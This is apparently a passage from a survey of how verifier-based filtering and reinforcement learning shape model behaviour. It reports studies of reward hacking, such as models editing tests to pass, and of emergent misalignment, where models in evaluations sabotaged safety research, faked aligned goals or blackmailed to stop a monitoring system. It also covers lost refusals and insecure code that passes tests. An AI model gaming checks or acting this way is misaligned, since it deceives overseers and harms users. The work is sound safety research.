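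In a controlled experiment, Helff and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter Olmo model twice, once with the original verifier and once with a stricter one that renamed the trains before checking. Under the original verifier, the rewards with and without renaming rose together until about step 250. Then the reward without renaming kept rising while the other levelled off, and by step 500 the gap was about 3.5 points out of 10. Under the stricter verifier, the gap stayed close to zero throughout. This is good evidence that the weaker verifier caused the shortcuts, though it comes from one run of each kind on one type of puzzle.

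The fix took little effort because the researchers knew which property the shortcut lacked. They only had to change the task so that a real rule would still work, without describing every possible shortcut.

### One filter or many rounds

A one-off filter copies exploits into a dataset at whatever rate they occur among accepted outputs. Suppose a model games the test in 1% of its attempts and always passes when it does. In the other 99% it tries to solve the problem honestly and succeeds 20% of the time. Gamed outputs then make up

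$$\frac{0.01}{0.01 + 0.99 \times 0.20} \approx 4.8\%$$

of the accepted data. If training stops there, the model learns from a dataset with that share of gamed examples.

If developers repeat the process on new problems, the share of gaming compounds, as in the earlier example of two writing styles, but much faster. If the model copies the accepted proportions exactly and gets no better at honest work, each round multiplies the odds of gaming by 5. Gaming then rises from 1% of attempts to about 5%, then 20%, 56% and 86%. If honest attempts succeeded 90% of the time, each round would multiply the odds by only 1.1. This suggests that gaming should spread fastest on hard tasks, which fits the results of Helff and colleagues.

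In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) studied whether a small number of gamed examples in a filtered dataset affected later reinforcement learning. The task was to reach a target number by combining given numbers with arithmetic. The model received one file with the problem and another with the test, and it could change either. A separate program, not used in training, checked whether the model had solved the original problem.

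OpenAI's o4-mini wrote about 16,000 solutions, and the researchers kept the 15,599 that passed the test. About 1.2% of these, or roughly 190, had gamed it. The researchers fine-tuned six smaller models on this dataset. None of these models had learned to game the test during reinforcement learning alone, and they still almost never gamed it after fine-tuning.

During subsequent reinforcement learning with the same test, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B began gaming the test within 100 steps and did so in 80% to 90% of outputs at their peaks. Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero, while Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%. A low gaming rate after fine-tuning therefore does not show that a dataset is safe for later training.

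The demonstrations also seem to have influenced how the model cheated. Qwen2.5-7B almost always interfered with the test, as o4-mini had sometimes done. Qwen2.5-3B, which learned to cheat from reinforcement learning alone, changed the problem instead. The two models also differ in size, so the demonstrations may explain only part of this difference.

Khalifa and colleagues then varied the share of gamed examples in datasets of 2,000 examples. For Llama-3.2-3B, shares of 5%, 10% and 20% all eventually led to gaming in about 80% of outputs, with larger shares reaching that level sooner. The 5% dataset contained only 100 gamed examples, while the larger dataset had contained about 190 and led to gaming in less than 20% of outputs. The share of gamed examples therefore seems to matter more than the number.

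These results support checking a dataset with a stronger verifier before training, even if that verifier is too slow to use at every step of reinforcement learning. In this task, checking each example against the original problem would have removed all the gamed ones, but most tasks have no such exact check.

### From gaming tests to wider misconduct

Khalifa and colleagues found that models trained to game the number puzzle also cheated more on ordinary programming problems. They showed these models some of the tests and hid the rest, then used a language model to flag programs that handled only the visible cases. They measured transfer only to programming tasks, so their results don't show whether a small share of gamed examples also affects behaviour unrelated to tests.

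A broader effect, *emergent misalignment*, occurs when training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) traces the term to Betley and colleagues, who in 2025 fine-tuned a model to write insecure code without admitting it. The model then gave harmful or deceptive answers to questions unrelated to code.

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported a similar effect from reinforcement learning in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. According to Jose and Stastny's summary, models that learned to exploit weak programming tests later reasoned about harmful goals, sabotaged safety research and pretended to share their developers' aims. In *School of Reward Hacks* (2025), Taylor and colleagues found emergent misalignment after training on demonstrations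 of gaming. This result is more relevant to filtered datasets, because the gamed examples that pass a filter are also demonstrations.

The usual explanation is that a model has already learned from its general training text to associate cheating with other bad behaviour, so training that makes cheating more likely makes the other behaviour more likely too. If this is right, how far the bad behaviour spreads depends partly on what the cheating seems to mean in context, and developers might prevent the spread without stopping the cheating.

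Jose and Stastny reproduced the effect with Llama-3.3-70B. They made the tests wrong for 103 programming problems, so that a model could pass only by exploiting a weakness, and included hints about the weaknesses in the instructions. They trained the model with GRPO for 24 steps and compared it with models trained on a version of the tasks without the weaknesses.

The measure of misconduct combined ten scores. Eight came from conversations in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 probed the model for bad behaviour and rated it. The other two came from scenarios in which the model could blackmail someone to stop the installation of a monitoring system, or frame a colleague to gain influence. Misconduct rose as the models learned to exploit the tests, but it did not rise in runs where the models never learned to.

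The results are unlikely to come from training in general, because the experiment compared runs that learned to exploit the tests with runs that didn't. But it involved one model and a small set of problems, and honest work could never earn the reward, whereas in most real training it sometimes does. A language model also did the scoring, so the results depend on what that model classifies as misconduct.

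### Changing the instructions

In *inoculation prompting*, developers add a statement to the training instructions that the unwanted behaviour is acceptable in this case, then leave it out when people use the model. Jose and Stastny told the model that "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case". It still learned to exploit the tests, but its misconduct scores were about the same as those of models that never learned to. MacDiarmid and colleagues had found inoculation prompting the most reliable of the remedies they tried.

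The proposed explanation is that cheating against instructions suggests a generally dishonest character, while cheating with permission does not. The method therefore limits how far the habit spreads but does not fix the verifier. Jose and Stastny note that the method can even make a model learn to exploit tests faster.

The evidence on inoculation prompting is also divided. In a separate 2026 reproduction, Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit in the models they tested. Jose and Stastny got their positive result in a different training environment, although they used some of the same tests of misconduct. Nobody seems to have shown which difference explains the conflicting results, so developers would need to test the method on their own model before relying on it.

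Researchers first developed inoculation prompting for supervised fine-tuning, so developers could in principle use it on a filtered dataset. They could add the permission to examples known to be gamed, but they could just as well delete those examples. The problem is harder when nobody has found the gamed examples. Adding a general statement to every prompt might help, though Jose's earlier work suggests that complex traits need specific prompts.

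Jose and Stastny also tried to change the model's beliefs before reinforcement learning, which would help if developers couldn't control the later instructions. They trained it on about 56,000 artificial documents that described exploiting tests as a useful way to find and fix weaknesses. The model then spoke favourably of exploiting tests and defended that view when challenged. But once it learned to exploit the tests, it behaved worse than models that had never seen the documents, scoring 0.37 to 0.55 across runs to their 0.25 to 0.36.

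The documents had already increased misconduct in the monitoring scenario before any reinforcement learning, but the difference remained when Jose and Stastny excluded that scenario. They suggest that the documents strengthened the model's existing link between cheating and misconduct instead of breaking it. When other documents linked exploiting tests to particular ethical views, models that learned to exploit tests adopted those views. So it may be easier to teach a model a new association than to remove an old one. Asking the model what it believes didn't reveal this difference.

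## What do accepted examples carry that the verifier never examined?

Correctly accepted outputs can teach a model something unwanted, just as exploits can. Fine-tuning makes every part of an accepted example more probable, but the verifier may have checked only the last line. In a worked math solution, nearly everything before the final answer enters the dataset unchecked.

### Right answers, wrong reasoning

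Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) measured how often solutions with correct answers contain faulty steps in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. They trained two versions of a 70-billion-parameter model on the GSM8K arithmetic problems. The outcome-based version used STaR's method, which trains a model on its own solutions that reach the correct answer. The step-based version learned to imitate complete human-written solutions. Each model then wrote 96 solutions per problem and gave the most common answer. Human raters looked for faulty steps in solutions to 200 problems that each model had answered correctly.

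The two models had similar error rates on final answers, 23.5% for the outcome-based model and 22.3% for the imitator. But 19.8% of the outcome-based model's correct answers contained at least one faulty step, compared with 11.4% of the imitator's. The raters often disagreed about what counts as a fault. The figures would be 7.9% and 4.8% if both raters had to object, and 31.7% and 18.0% if one objection was enough. The outcome-based model did worse under either rule, though the size of the gap is uncertain.

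A final-answer check gives the same verdict to a flawless solution and to one that reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning. In one problem, a man goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time, and the task is to find how many masks he uses in two days. The outcome-based model multiplied 3 by 2 and then 6 by 2 to get the correct answer, 12, but its justification for the second multiplication was "there are 2 days in a day". Uesato and colleagues chose this as an especially bad case.

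Uesato and colleagues also tried choosing among the 96 solutions with a scoring model instead of a vote. This cut the share of correct answers with faulty steps to 12.4% for the outcome-based model and 4.4% for the imitator. The scoring model had learned only from final answers, yet it agreed with human judgments of individual steps 85% of the time and with its own training labels only 77%. They suspect that recognising a sound step is easier for a model than working out the answer. A scoring model that had learned from human labels for each step lowered the 4.4% only slightly, to 3.5%. They warn that this may not hold outside mathematics, where bad steps can be a good way to get a high score.

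Newer models solve much harder problems, but their correct answers still often come with bad proofs. *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025) reports a manual check of the proofs behind correct final answers to competition problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro, o4-mini and o3 had similar final-answer accuracy, but only 59.5% of o3's answers contained a correct proof. OpenAI hasn't disclosed how it trained o3, so this doesn't show that final-answer rewards caused the problem. Still, a developer who filtered o3's solutions by final answer would collect many invalid proofs. Rao and colleagues' human graders also found many faulty solutions among accepted answers.

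Grading whole proofs by hand is slow, so researchers have built automatic graders. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) tested one on 840 solutions by 14 models. The average grade it gave each model correlated closely with the average from human experts (0.96 on basic problems and 0.93 on advanced ones). This makes the grader useful for ranking models, but a filter has to judge each proof correctly. Close averages don't show that it can, because grades that are too high and too low can cancel out. The paper recommends using the grader alongside human checks.

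*Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) shows how that cancelling can happen. Its grader scored 10.8% of solutions more than a point too high and 12.2% more than a point too low. It sometimes mistook a false claim that ruined the whole proof for a missing justification and awarded partial credit. It also made the most errors on solutions by o3, the model that powered the grader, so developers who use a model to filter its own proofs should be especially careful.

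### What a reasoning trace teaches

*Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025) tested whether training on faulty reasoning makes a model worse at finding answers. It used *traces*, the text a model writes before its answer, in a form that a program could check exactly.

The task was to find a path through a maze on a 30 × 30 grid. The traces came from A\*, a standard search algorithm that keeps a list of cells to explore. For each cell, A\* records the number of steps from the start, $g$, and an estimate of the remaining distance,

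$$h = |x - x_{\text{goal}}| + |y - y_{\text{goal}}|,$$

and it always explores the cell with the smallest $g + h$ next. Suppose the start is (1, 3) and the goal is (2, 5). When A\* adds the neighbouring cell (1, 4) to its list, $g$ is 1 and $h$ is 1 + 1 = 2, so the trace contains the line `create 1 4 c1 c2`. A validator replays these operations and rejects the whole trace if one of them is illegal, for example because it enters a wall, or if the trace leads to a different path from the one in the answer.

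Valmeekam and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on 500,000 mazes with correct traces and correct paths. They trained others on the same mazes and paths, but paired each maze with the trace of an unrelated one. They then trained both kinds of model further with GRPO, which rewarded only the path. The table shows results on new mazes of the type each model had trained on. The "valid" columns give the share of correct paths that followed a valid trace.

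| Mazes | Training traces | Correct paths | Valid | Correct after GRPO | Valid after GRPO |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Without loops | Correct | 79.9% | 97.1% | 89.6% | 98.2% |
| Without loops | Swapped | 83.3% | 0% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Random walls | Correct | 56.2% | 81.1% | 89.1% | 43.4% |
| Random walls | Swapped | 89.1% | 0% | 98.5% | 0% |

Models trained on irrelevant traces found at least as many correct paths as models trained on correct traces. Traces still helped, because a model trained on the loop-free mazes without them solved only 10.0%. In the mazes with random walls, GRPO made the model trained on correct traces much better at finding paths, but its traces became less valid, which a verifier that checked only the path would have missed.

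A low validity figure can mean occasional slips in mostly sound work. A trace of 4,250 tokens contains roughly 850 operations, and a model that got each one right 99.9% of the time would produce a fully valid trace only 43% of the time. Such slips don't explain the swapped traces, which had nothing to do with the maze in the question.

Nobody knows exactly why irrelevant traces help. They may give the network more computation before it answers. *State over Tokens* (2025) argues that reasoning tokens help produce the answer but don't faithfully explain the computation behind it, even when people can read them as logical steps. If so, a trace can teach a model to use the extra computation without teaching it the method the words describe.

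Some evidence comes from outside mazes. Valmeekam and colleagues got largely consistent results when they fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a model with ordinary general training, and they report similar findings from a companion study of question answering. Ahmad and colleagues' result with R1's failing solutions supports the same conclusion, though less clearly, because those solutions came from harder problems.

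Faulty traces may still do harm in a filtered dataset. In a smaller experiment with 50,000 mazes, Valmeekam and colleagues swapped only some of the traces. Accuracy fell at first as the swapped share grew, then recovered as it approached 100%. They infer that consistency matters more than correctness. A dataset filtered by final answer usually mixes sound and unsound reasoning, so it resembles the middle of that range more than either end, although its faults are subtler than a trace from the wrong maze.

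The models also learned to write the kind of trace they had trained on. The swapped-trace models never produced a valid trace, and GRPO did not reward them for producing one. This matters little if people only want the path, but much more if they want a proof, a lesson for a student, or reasoning that an auditor can read.

### Traits that survive a filter

*Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that training a model on examples that all had honest solutions still made it cheat more. Each task was a short programming problem with test cases, one of which was wrong. A program could pass every test only by treating the wrong case as an exception, which the researchers counted as a hack.

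The researchers first instructed GPT-4o-mini to pass the tests even if it had to special-case them, and it hacked 28% of the time. They sampled ten solutions per problem, removed the hacks with a language-model judge, and checked the rest by hand, catching two or three more hacks. This left 146 examples. They then deleted the instruction from the examples and trained GPT-4o-mini on them.

On new problems from the same collection, the trained model hacked significantly more often than the original model. When the researchers kept the instruction in the training examples, hacking fell, so the effect depended on changing the prompt.

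The habit probably came from the reasoning in the examples. Half of the examples mentioned the tests, 32% included a stated intention to pass them, and 20% noted that a test was wrong. In one, the task was to return the smallest of three numbers, and a test gave 20 as the smallest of 10, 20 and 0. The reasoning discussed adding a condition to work around this, but the final program was correct. In another, the reasoning included a plan to sometimes return the wrong number to match the tests, but the program always returned the right one. Training rewards the model for such reasoning as well as for the correct program.

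Several readers suggested training a model on the programs alone, without the reasoning, but the researchers didn't run that experiment. If hacking stopped rising under those conditions, that would be much stronger evidence for this explanation.

The effect also depended on the starting model. The same examples increased hacking in GPT-4o but reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already hacked often. For those two models, learning to finish honestly seems to have outweighed learning to think about cheating. In every model tested, deleting the instruction still led to more hacking than keeping it.

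The researchers report that training on honest examples without the instruction produced nearly as much hacking as training on only hacks with the instruction. One reader objected, rightly it seems, that this comparison is misleading because a model trained with the instruction can learn to hack only when told to. When the researchers also deleted the instruction from the hacks, the resulting model hacked the most, as one would expect.

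The post describes one kind of coding task, and the researchers say the mechanism almost certainly isn't why leading models cheat today. But developers sometimes generate examples under one prompt and train under another. In PACE, the model sees the correct answer while it repairs a failed solution, but not in the training prompt. Inoculation prompting does the reverse by adding permission to cheat only during training.

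Data can also carry a trait without any readable sign of it. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud et al., 2025) reported that a teacher model's preference passed to a student through filtered sequences of numbers. A filter that looks for suspicious content can't remove such a trait if no sequence looks suspicious.

This kind of transfer should disappear when the teacher and student start from different base models, which the reward-hacking experiment used as a test. Examples from GPT-4o-mini raised hacking in the other three models, relative to training with the instruction in place, so hidden signals can't be the whole explanation. They may add to the effect in GPT-4o-mini, where it was strongest. Using a teacher from a different model family may therefore reduce hidden transfer, but it won't stop a student from copying what is visible in the examples. Li and colleagues note that teachers also pass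 on how they format answers, express uncertainty, use tools and decide when to stop.

### Checking every step

Developers can also verify the reasoning with a *process reward model*, which scores each step of a solution, but training one requires a label for every step. Human labels are expensive and inconsistent. *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites a project in which researchers discarded 30% of the solutions because annotators disagreed too much.

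A common automatic method restarts a model from a given step $n$ times and counts how often it reaches the correct answer $a^*$. If the restarts give answers $a_1, \dots, a_n$, the step's score is

$$q = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}(a_i = a^*).$$

This still scores a step by the final answer. The sentence about "2 days in a day" would probably score well, because a model that continues from it will usually still reach 12.

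Kamoi and colleagues' method, FoVer, uses formal tools to label the steps instead. A language model writes a solution in formal notation, and a solver called Z3 checks each step of the logic problems. Suppose the premises are $A \to B$, $B \to C$ and $A$, and the question is whether $C$ follows. The model correctly answers yes and gives two steps:

1. From $A \to B$ and $A$, conclude $B$.
2. From $B$ and $A \to B$, conclude $C$.

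For each step, Z3 looks for a case in which everything the step relies on is true but its conclusion is false. That means trying to satisfy these two formulas:

$$(\lnot A \lor B) \land A \land \lnot B, \qquad B \land (\lnot A \lor B) \land \lnot C.$$

Nothing satisfies the first formula, so step 1 is valid. Setting $B$ to true and $C$ to false satisfies the second, so step 2 is invalid. The model should have used $B \to C$. A check of the final answer alone would have accepted the whole solution.

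The proof assistant Isabelle likewise labeled steps as correct or wrong for arithmetic word problems. The full dataset contains 40,000 steps, half of them wrong. Kamoi and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on these labels, then tested them on mathematical reasoning in ordinary English. They measured how often a model scores a random correct step above a random wrong one, which would be 50% by guessing. This rose from 67.4% to 77.3% for Llama and from 75.9% to 85.8% for Qwen, so training on formal notation helped with English.

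The benefit was smaller when the models picked the best of seven solutions. Average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks rose from 53.0% to 54.7% with Llama and from 64.8% to 66.2% with Qwen. A model can get better at finding bad steps without choosing many more correct answers, since some solutions with bad steps still reach the right answer.

Training on formal labels can also make a model too strict. In one problem, the task was to find the whole number $x$ between 4.2 and 245/45. The solution rounded 245/45 to 5.44, which doesn't affect the answer, but the FoVer-trained Llama model scored that step 0.68, while the same model without FoVer training scored it 1.00. If developers used such scores as a filter, they might discard solutions that a teacher would accept.

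A more basic objection is that the process reward model is itself a language model. Z3 and Isabelle supply its training labels, but neither checks the English steps that the finished model scores. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that a learned step judge is opaque and can be gamed, which are the problems developers avoid by using programmatic checks on final results.

### Turning a step into a formal claim

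The alternative is to translate each English step and check it with a proof assistant. *FaithSieve* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways this can go wrong.

A verifier can miss a false step when it checks several steps at once. Suppose a proof states that $n$ is odd, so $n^2$ is even, so $n^2 + n$ is even. The conclusion is true for every whole number, so Lean can prove it directly from the assumption that $n$ is odd. The claim that $n^2$ is even is false, since $3^2 = 9$, but the error shows up only if someone submits that step to Lean separately.

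The second is to check the wrong claim. If a proof moves from $x^2 = 9$ to $x = 3$, it omits the case $x = -3$. A translator might add the condition $x > 0$, perhaps because the sentence seems to need it. Lean can then prove the translated statement, and the check misses the mistake in the original proof.

FaithSieve tries to find the first wrong step in a proof while avoiding both problems:

1. A language model splits the proof into small transitions. For each, it records the available assumptions and the current goal before and after.
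2. It gives every transition a suspicion score from 0 to 1. The system concentrates on the earliest one above 0.6 and a few that come before it.
3. It turns each of these transitions into an explicit claim, using a template for that type of reasoning. If a proof splits into cases, for instance, the claim may be that the cases cover every possibility.
4. It translates the claim into Lean, and a second check compares the translation with the original. Simple numerical claims go to a calculator program instead.
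5. If the translation is close enough, another model tries to prove it in Lean, or to prove its negation if the step looks wrong.

The comparison in the fourth stage produces a score,

$$S = \sqrt{S_{\text{prem}} \times S_{\text{conc}}} \times S_{\text{hol}},$$

where $S_{\text{prem}}$ measures how well the translation preserves the assumptions, $S_{\text{conc}}$ how well it preserves the conclusion, and $S_{\text{hol}}$ whether the whole statement has the right direction and structure. If a translation drops one of four assumptions and is otherwise perfect, $S_{\text{prem}}$ is 0.75 and $S$ is about 0.87. That is a high score for a statement that may mean something quite different, which is presumably why the system also sets minimums for critical components. A language model assigns all these scores, so the method still relies on a judge to decide whether Lean is checking the right thing.

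Wang and colleagues tested the system on 350 olympiad-style proofs that experts had marked. With GPT-5.4, it gave exactly the right verdict, including the location of the first error, for 81.4% of them. GPT-5.4 alone got 72.3% right when it just read each proof. When they removed the check on translations, accuracy fell to 70.9%, so unfiltered evidence from Lean was no better than none. When they stopped splitting the proofs into small transitions, accuracy fell to 60.9%.

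Lean's formal checks accounted for only part of the improvement. With the smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, small transitions and language-model review raised accuracy from 53.7% to 71.1%, and adding the formal checks raised it to 74.0%. The checks helped GPT-5.4 more, raising its score from 73.4% to 81.4%.

Wang and colleagues sensibly treat a failed proof attempt as inconclusive, because Lean may time out or lack a definition even when the step is sound. *LeanPRM* (2026) describes a dataset of 10,634 English proofs whose steps were labelled automatically using Lean. When Claude Opus 5 audited 30 steps that the pipeline had classified as mathematical errors, it judged 13 to be sound, mostly in cases where Lean had failed for formal reasons. It disputed only one of 52 proofs that the pipeline had labelled correct.

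*LeanSide* (2026) reports a similar imbalance. Its system rarely accepted incorrect or incomplete proofs from its user studies, but of 56 fully correct proofs, it marked 11 as containing an error and 4 as incomplete. A filter with that error rate would discard about a quarter of the correct proofs.

FaithSieve's verdict of "correct" is also much weaker than a formal proof. The system uses Lean to check only some of a proof's transitions, and if it finds no reliable evidence of an error, a language model makes the final decision. In the olympiad set, it misjudged whether a proof was valid in about one case in sixteen.

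Even perfect step-checking would fail to remove much of the reward-hacking data. GPT-4o-mini was correct when it wrote that a test expected the wrong minimum, and when it considered a workaround, it made no mathematical claim that Lean could prove or refute.

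## What happens to behaviour that no specification states?

Even a verifier that checks every step tests only the properties in its specification. People also want a model to admit when it doesn't know something, write code that attackers can't exploit, and refuse to help with crimes, but an answer key covers none of these behaviours. When developers train a model on outputs that pass, an unstated behaviour can stay the same, drift, or disappear if it makes outputs less likely to pass.

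Elementary probability gives a first idea of which to expect. Let $b$ be 1 if an output shows the behaviour and 0 if it doesn't. As before, $v$ is the verifier's verdict and $Z$ the pass rate. Filtering changes the share of outputs with the behaviour by

$$P(b=1 \mid \text{accepted}) - P(b=1) = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(b,v)}{Z}.$$

The covariance is positive when outputs with the behaviour pass more often than the others, and negative when they pass less often. Suppose 20% of a model's programs check their input for attacks. These pass 30% of the time, because the check sometimes makes them too slow for the tests, while the other programs pass 50% of the time. The overall pass rate is 46%, so the programs with the check make up $0.06/0.46$, or about 13%, of the accepted data. If both kinds passed equally often, the share would stay at 20%.

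Cho, Song and colleagues (2025) prove in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* that RLVR similarly leaves the share of safe answers unchanged if safety and success are statistically independent. But both results describe a model's answers to a given prompt under idealised training. Researchers still have to measure how training on mathematics changes a model's answers to, say, a request for help with a crime.

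### Admitting ignorance

"I don't know" never matches an answer key, so the verifier always marks it wrong. For *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) trained four small models on about 40,000 competition problems, all of which had answers, then tested them on problems that lacked some necessary information. In one, someone erases a number from a list of consecutive integers, and the task is to find it from the average of the rest. The original problem said that the list started at 1. The test version left this out, so many answers were possible, but a model with ordinary RLVR training assumed that the list had 18 numbers and answered 37.

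After reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct replied "I don't know" to 8% of a set of unanswerable word problems, down from 30%. The reward caused this drop, because a refusal always scored 0 while a guess occasionally scored 1. Filtering a dataset against an answer key would also remove every refusal, although Shi and colleagues tested only reinforcement learning.

They then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions and rewarded the model for refusing those. Its refusal rate on the word problems rose to 85%. Its accuracy fell from 90% to 85% on GSM8K and from 57% to 50% on a small set of contest problems. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, barely learned to refuse until unanswerable problems made up 30% of its training problems.

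Some of the lost accuracy may come from the reward. Suppose a problem is unanswerable with probability $u$, and the model solves it with probability $p$ when it is answerable. The expected reward is then $(1-u)p$ for answering and $u$ for refusing. With $u = 10\%$ and $p = 5\%$, these are 0.045 and 0.10, so the model does better by refusing even though the problem is probably answerable.

The refusals also extended to factual questions that nobody can answer, such as where all the aliens live. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 99% of these, compared with 9% after ordinary RLVR. But all the answerable questions in the tests were mathematical, so the results don't show whether the model would also refuse factual questions it could answer.

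### Confidence

A model is *calibrated* if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, a set of questions about short passages. They removed some of the passages that contained the answers, so the model often had to guess. They rewarded one version only for correct answers and asked for its confidence only during testing.

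The table shows the calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence. The last two columns show averages over six other sets of questions.

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy elsewhere | Calibration error |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
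| Reward for correctness and calibration | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

Rewarding correctness did not make the model's confidence more realistic, although calibration on HotpotQA seems to have improved. Its accuracy of 63% and calibration error of 0.37 are what a model would get by claiming to be 100% sure of every answer. The figures for the other questions fit the same pattern. Before training, its average confidence can't have been more than about 93% on either set of questions. Training therefore raised its confidence to near certainty, although no reward depended on confidence. There was no KL penalty to hold the model near its starting behaviour.

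The third version also stated its confidence $q$ during training and received

$$R = c - (q - c)^2,$$

where $c$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If an answer is correct with probability $p$, the average reward is highest when $q = p$, where it equals $p^2$. The model therefore earns most by choosing the answer most likely to be right and reporting its true chance of success.

With a logarithmic penalty, which is also common in forecasting, a model could score better by being wrong on purpose. An honest answer with a 50% chance of being right would earn $0.5 - 0.69 = -0.19$ on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence would earn 0.

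### Refusing harmful requests

Cho and colleagues gave harmful requests from five collections to Qwen2.5 models before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards on mathematics or programming. They used an automatic classifier to identify harmful answers. The share of harmful answers fell by about 3 percentage points on average, so safety behaviour mostly survived. It rose by about 25 points for two 32-billion-parameter models that other teams had fine-tuned on written reasoning.

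The RLVR average combines results that differ by model and by collection of requests. The 32-billion-parameter RLVR model's rate of harmful answers rose from 9.9% to 15.7% on the largest collection but changed little on the other four. The largest decreases in harmful answers came from a mathematics model that had initially given harmful answers to 63% of the requests in the largest collection, so it had less safety to lose.

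The comparison also can't show that a filter is worse for safety than a reward, because the fine-tuned models learned from reasoning that other models had written, while the RLVR models learned from their own outputs. Shenfeld and colleagues found that models drift less when they learn from their own correct answers. A filter on a model's own outputs might therefore preserve refusals too, but Cho and colleagues didn't test one.

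Safety and success are less likely to be independent when the rewarded skill can itself do harm. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning* (2025) tested models trained with reinforcement learning to use a search engine. They still refused most harmful requests. But when an attack prompted them to search, they made a series of harmful searches and scored lower on safety than before this training. Reinforcement learning caused this decline, which an ordinary test of refusals would not have detected.

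*Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) reports that training on harmless reasoning problems can make models more willing to comply with requests in general. Some of the trained models played down the harm in a request in their reasoning, then helped with it. Adding a small amount of safety reasoning to the training data largely fixed this without hurting the models' other reasoning.

### Code that passes its tests

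A program that unpacks archives can work correctly on ordinary archives and still let a specially made one overwrite files elsewhere on the computer. Unless the tests include such an archive, a verifier will accept the program.

*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) contains 450 tasks built from 150 real vulnerabilities. The instructions described what the code should do and never mentioned security. One set of hidden tests checked whether the code worked, and another attacked the running program. Six leading coding agents wrote working code for 73.6% to 91.3% of the tasks, but the best, Claude Fable 5, wrote code that was both working and secure for only 25.1%. The agents almost never fixed weaknesses that depended on an unstated policy, such as who may see a record.

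These figures overstate the danger in ordinary code, because Wu and colleagues favoured the hardest vulnerabilities. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on 119 smaller tasks, 13% of programs from GPT-5.6 Sol and 28% from Gemini 3.1 Pro worked but were insecure. In all seven model families studied, the newest release wrote secure, working code more often than the first.

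Some weaknesses got worse in newer models, though. Earlier models solved one task with a plain text search, but the newest flagships from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek treated the user's text as a regular expression, a pattern language in which a malicious pattern can keep a computer busy for a very long time. Both papers show that code can pass functional tests and still have such weaknesses, but neither compares models trained with and without a verifier, so they can't show that filtering or rewards caused them.

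Developers can sometimes make a secure choice necessary for code to pass its tests. In one type of task, a program has to check the signature on a login token. Among working programs, 73% of those in Go did this insecurely, compared with only 4% of those in Python. The Python library won't read a token unless the programmer names the signature algorithm, so a program that skips this step fails even a test that doesn't check security.

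Asking for security is less effective. *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026) ran Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on 48 tasks. When the instructions also asked for secure code, the share of secure programs rose from 87.1% to 91.2%, but the share of working programs fell from 94.2% to 88.8%. The share of programs that were both secure and working rose by only about one percentage point.

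Working, secure code may still be too poor for a project to accept. For *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, which studies the abilities of AI systems, asked four maintainers of three open-source projects to review 296 patches written by AI agents, without telling them who wrote each one. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted. They approved only 68% of these, so METR divided the agents' approval rates by 0.68. Even after this adjustment, the share of tasks with patches the maintainers approved was about 24 percentage points lower than the share with patches that passed the automatic tests.

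Some of the rejected patches didn't fix the fault or broke other code, so the tests were too weak. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, which the tests didn't cover. GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet passed the tests on 61 and 63 of 95 tasks, but GPT-5's patches had more code quality problems. METR trained no models, so the study shows only that a test-based filter would let such patches through. METR also notes that the agents had one attempt and no feedback, and that better instructions might fix many of the problems.

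### Instructions that a program can check

Some instructions are easy to turn into specifications. A program can count words, look for commas or check that an answer is valid JSON, a standard data format. IFEval, a widely used test, contains 25 types of these constraints in about 540 prompts, according to *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026).

In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025), Pyatkin and colleagues tested models on 58 new types of constraint. They found that most models had overfitted to a small set of constraints and struggled with unfamiliar ones. This failure to generalise isn't necessarily a loss of ability, since a model can improve on the constraints it practises without getting worse at others. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) notes that RLVR on instructions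 also improved performance on new constraints. It also cites studies in which models became worse at following instructions after training that emphasised long reasoning or checkable answers, apparently because of that training.

Pyatkin and colleagues acknowledge that people often give instructions no program can easily check, and that checkable ones can seem contrived. A verifier can check "use no commas" but not "explain this to a worried parent", which is the kind of instruction that matters more to most users.

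### Adding more requirements

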